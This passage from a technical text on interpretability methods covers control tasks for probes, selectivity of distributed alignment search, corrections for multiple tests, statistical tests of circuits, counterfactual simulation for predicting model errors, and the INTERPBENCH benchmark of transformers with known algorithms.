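A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 per cent on a control task with meaningless labels. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, so it was about as accurate as the linear probe on the real task but did almost as well with meaningless labels. When Hewitt and Liang cut its hidden layer from 1,000 units to ten, its selectivity, the gap between its two scores, rose from 4.5 to 16.6 points, while its accuracy on the real task fell only from 97.3 to 97.2 per cent.

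In *CausalGym*, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) adapted the method to swaps along a single direction, using 29 grammatical tasks. In one task, a swap should change the model's next word from "he" to "she". In the control version, it should change "dog" to "give", two words unrelated to the sentence. DAS learned a direction from 400 examples and was scored on 100 others. Arora and colleagues compared this direction with the one a linear probe uses. They measured each effect as a log odds-ratio, where zero means the swap did nothing.

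| Pythia model | DAS, effect | Probe, effect | DAS, selectivity | Probe, selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million parameters | 3.94 | 1.16 | 1.84 | 1.38 |
| 410 million | 10.24 | 3.69 | 3.96 | 4.20 |
| 6.9 billion | 9.95 | 3.42 | 2.48 | 3.79 |

(The probe's selectivity exceeds its effect because some of its control effects were negative.)

DAS had more than twice the probe's effect in all nine models, but the probe was more selective in the six larger ones. Much of DAS's apparent advantage came from its ability to produce whatever output the researchers asked for. Held-out data did not reveal this, because DAS could also shift the odds between "dog" and "give" on examples it had not trained on. Random directions had almost no effect on the real tasks, but they are too weak a control because nobody had searched for them.

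A false rule such as "gender controls the verb" is a better control than giving each swap its own random answer, because a match with a false rule can generalise to new swaps. With random answers, no alignment can beat chance on new swaps, so the control detects only memorisation, which held-out swaps would reveal anyway.

The false rule should also be about as easy to fit as the real one. A language model constantly has to choose between "is" and "are", so it probably has a direction that controls the choice. It is much less likely to have one for "dog" and "give", so a control that uses those words may underestimate how well DAS can fit a rule about "is" and "are".

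*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but has only one label in the control task. The best model for a control task therefore only memorises labels, so the task does not closely resemble the real one.

In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), selectivity was misleading. One probe scored 74.48 per cent on the control task, which uses random labels. This was only 19.80 points below its score on the real task, so it looked like the least selective probe, but the paper's other results suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that hidden states can't carry information about random labels. That assumption does look doubtful, since a hidden state that records which word it belongs to contains everything the random label depends on.

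A control can also test a specific alternative explanation. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patches from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising position alone. One control tests for this by giving every state at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position.

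All 50 probes in the main experiments beat the second control, so position can't be the whole explanation. The margin averaged 0.284 in one model, Llama 3.1 8B, and 0.263 in the other, Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

### Rival algorithms and many tests

Another kind of control is to test a plausible rival algorithm, which helps only on swaps where the two algorithms predict different answers. In the adding task, the algorithms with S = x + y and S = y + z predict the same answer whenever x − z is the same in the base and the source. This is why the swap between (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6) gave 12 under both. With random digits, the two predictions differ on 93.3 per cent of swaps, so a handful would be enough to tell the algorithms apart. Other rivals differ on very few swaps, and then it is better to choose those swaps than to sample at random.

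In an example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, two neurons, A and B, each copy a true-or-false input, and the output is true if either neuron is true. If we judge an explanation only by setting every neuron outside it to false, then A alone, B alone and the pair all explain the output perfectly. But if we set A to true while the input is false, the output becomes true even though B is false, which rules out B alone. The matching test on B rules out A alone, leaving only the pair. More tests can only eliminate candidate explanations, so the right one must already be among them.

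Researchers who test many candidates can also correct for how many they test. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 1,000 alignments and an overall threshold of 5 per cent, the threshold for each alignment is 0.005 per cent. If c is 0.5, meeting that threshold takes 15 swaps, as in the table.

For 12 layers, the correction lowers the threshold to 0.0042, and a p-value that small needs at least 239 random copies of the network. Researchers can use fewer copies if they repeat the entire search on each one, including the choice of the best layer, and compare the trained network's best score with the best score from each copy. That is a single test, so 20 copies are enough. Either way, researchers have to include the attempts they discarded. No correction for luck can remove a false match that has a systematic cause.

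It also matters which side has to prove its case. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested six published circuits, of which two were built by hand and four came from trained transformers. Their strict tests check three things:

- whether the circuit and the full model are equally likely to outperform each other;
- whether performance without the circuit is unrelated to the full model's performance;
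- whether the circuit contains unnecessary connections.

The hand-built circuits passed all three tests. Of the others, a circuit for repeating earlier text passed two, a circuit for completing Python documentation passed one, and the remaining two passed none.

In these tests, however, a circuit passes if the data don't reveal a flaw, so a small sample makes passing easier. So does the Bonferroni correction, which Shi and colleagues apply when they test many connections. When a search found the alignment, the test should start by assuming that the match is luck, so that small samples and corrections make the claim harder to establish.

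Shi and colleagues also have a more flexible test, which accepts a circuit only if it imitates the model better than most randomly drawn circuits. They conclude that the published circuits are far from random. But a random circuit, like a random direction, is a weak baseline because no search produced it.

### Predicting behaviour on changed inputs

The checks so far either use the alignment to predict the results of swaps or compare its score with a control. An alignment is more convincing if it also helps to predict something else about the network. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) used alignments to predict when a language model would answer correctly.

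Their best method, counterfactual simulation, starts with a set of prompts that the model has answered correctly. For a new prompt, it records the hidden state that should hold the algorithm's variable and swaps it into the model's runs on several of the earlier prompts. If the outputs match the algorithm's predictions, the new prompt has probably produced a proper value of the variable, and the method predicts that the model will answer it correctly. If the outputs often differ from the algorithm's predictions, the method predicts a mistake. It needs no wrong answers as training examples.

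Huang and colleagues tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with five tasks and ten kinds of changed input, including typing errors, names from another language, and prices in lira instead of dollars. They scored the predictions on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, again on a scale where guessing gets 0.5.

Counterfactual simulation was the best method for eight of the ten changes. When the names in the indirect-object task came from another language, it scored 0.997, against 0.767 for the model's own confidence. When the currency changed, the scores were 0.856 and 0.631. Probes trained on hidden states chosen without regard to their causal role often did well on familiar inputs but were much less reliable on changed ones.

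Locations with higher IIA generally gave better predictions, but some in early layers had high IIA and still predicted poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model easily computes the quantities at these locations whether or not it answers correctly. A poor prediction is therefore not enough to refute an alignment.

A good prediction is stronger evidence than another high IIA on familiar inputs, because a table of memorised swaps would probably not predict well. But Huang and colleagues began with algorithms that earlier work had supported, so we can't tell from their results how often a false alignment would predict equally well.

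### Networks with a known answer

To count a method's false positives, we need networks whose algorithm we know. *INTERPBENCH* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) provides 86 small transformers for this purpose. For each of 85 of them, Gupta and colleagues used a tool called Tracr to convert a short program into transformer weights. Tracr's networks are unrealistic because most of their weights are zero, so Gupta and colleagues trained new networks to follow the same algorithms. The remaining network follows a simplified algorithm for the indirect-object task.

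The training method builds on interchange intervention training, which adjusts a network's weights until swaps of its assigned parts have the effects that the algorithm predicts. Interchange intervention training can leave unassigned parts that still affect the output. Suppose the algorithm computes V = 3x and then adds 2. A network has three hidden neurons that hold 3x, x and −x, and it outputs their sum plus 2. If we assign the first neuron to V, every swap of that neuron agrees with the algorithm. But if we swap the second neuron's value from a run with x = 4 into a run with x = 1, the output changes from 5 to 8, even though that neuron is not assigned to anything in the algorithm.

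Strict interchange intervention training also swaps the unassigned parts and penalises any change in the output. Gupta and colleagues trained their networks until both kinds of swap succeeded every time on the validation data. In networks trained without this penalty, some unassigned parts still had large effects on the output.

The same check is useful for networks that weren't trained this way. In the three-neuron AND network, single swaps of A and B did not reveal the bypass through C. Replacing only C's value on (1, 1) with its value on (0, 0) lowers the total from 2.8 to 2 and turns a correct "true" into "false". But single swaps can still miss two unassigned parts if each compensates when the other is swapped.

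Because the right parts are known, Gupta and colleagues could score five circuit-finding methods by how well they separated true connections from false ones. ACDC, which uses interventions to decide which connections belong, beat subnetwork probing (p ≈ 0.0004). An earlier comparison, based mostly on circuits found by hand, had no clear winner.

The known answer is certain only for the kind of intervention used in training. When Gupta and colleagues set parts to zero instead of swapping them, some unassigned parts affected the output, although zeroing is widely considered unreliable. The networks are also small, and each has a single task. Gupta and colleagues treat the benchmark as a minimum standard, because a method that fails on it is unlikely to be faithful in a large language model.

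They did not test DAS, because their networks assign variables to whole components rather than to directions within them. They suggest training networks that assign variables to directions. The earlier experiment with three pairs of objects did something similar on a small scale. In one of its networks, the wrong algorithm scored about 75 per cent with rotations, so a score of 75 per cent in that task is no evidence that the network runs the hypothesised algorithm.
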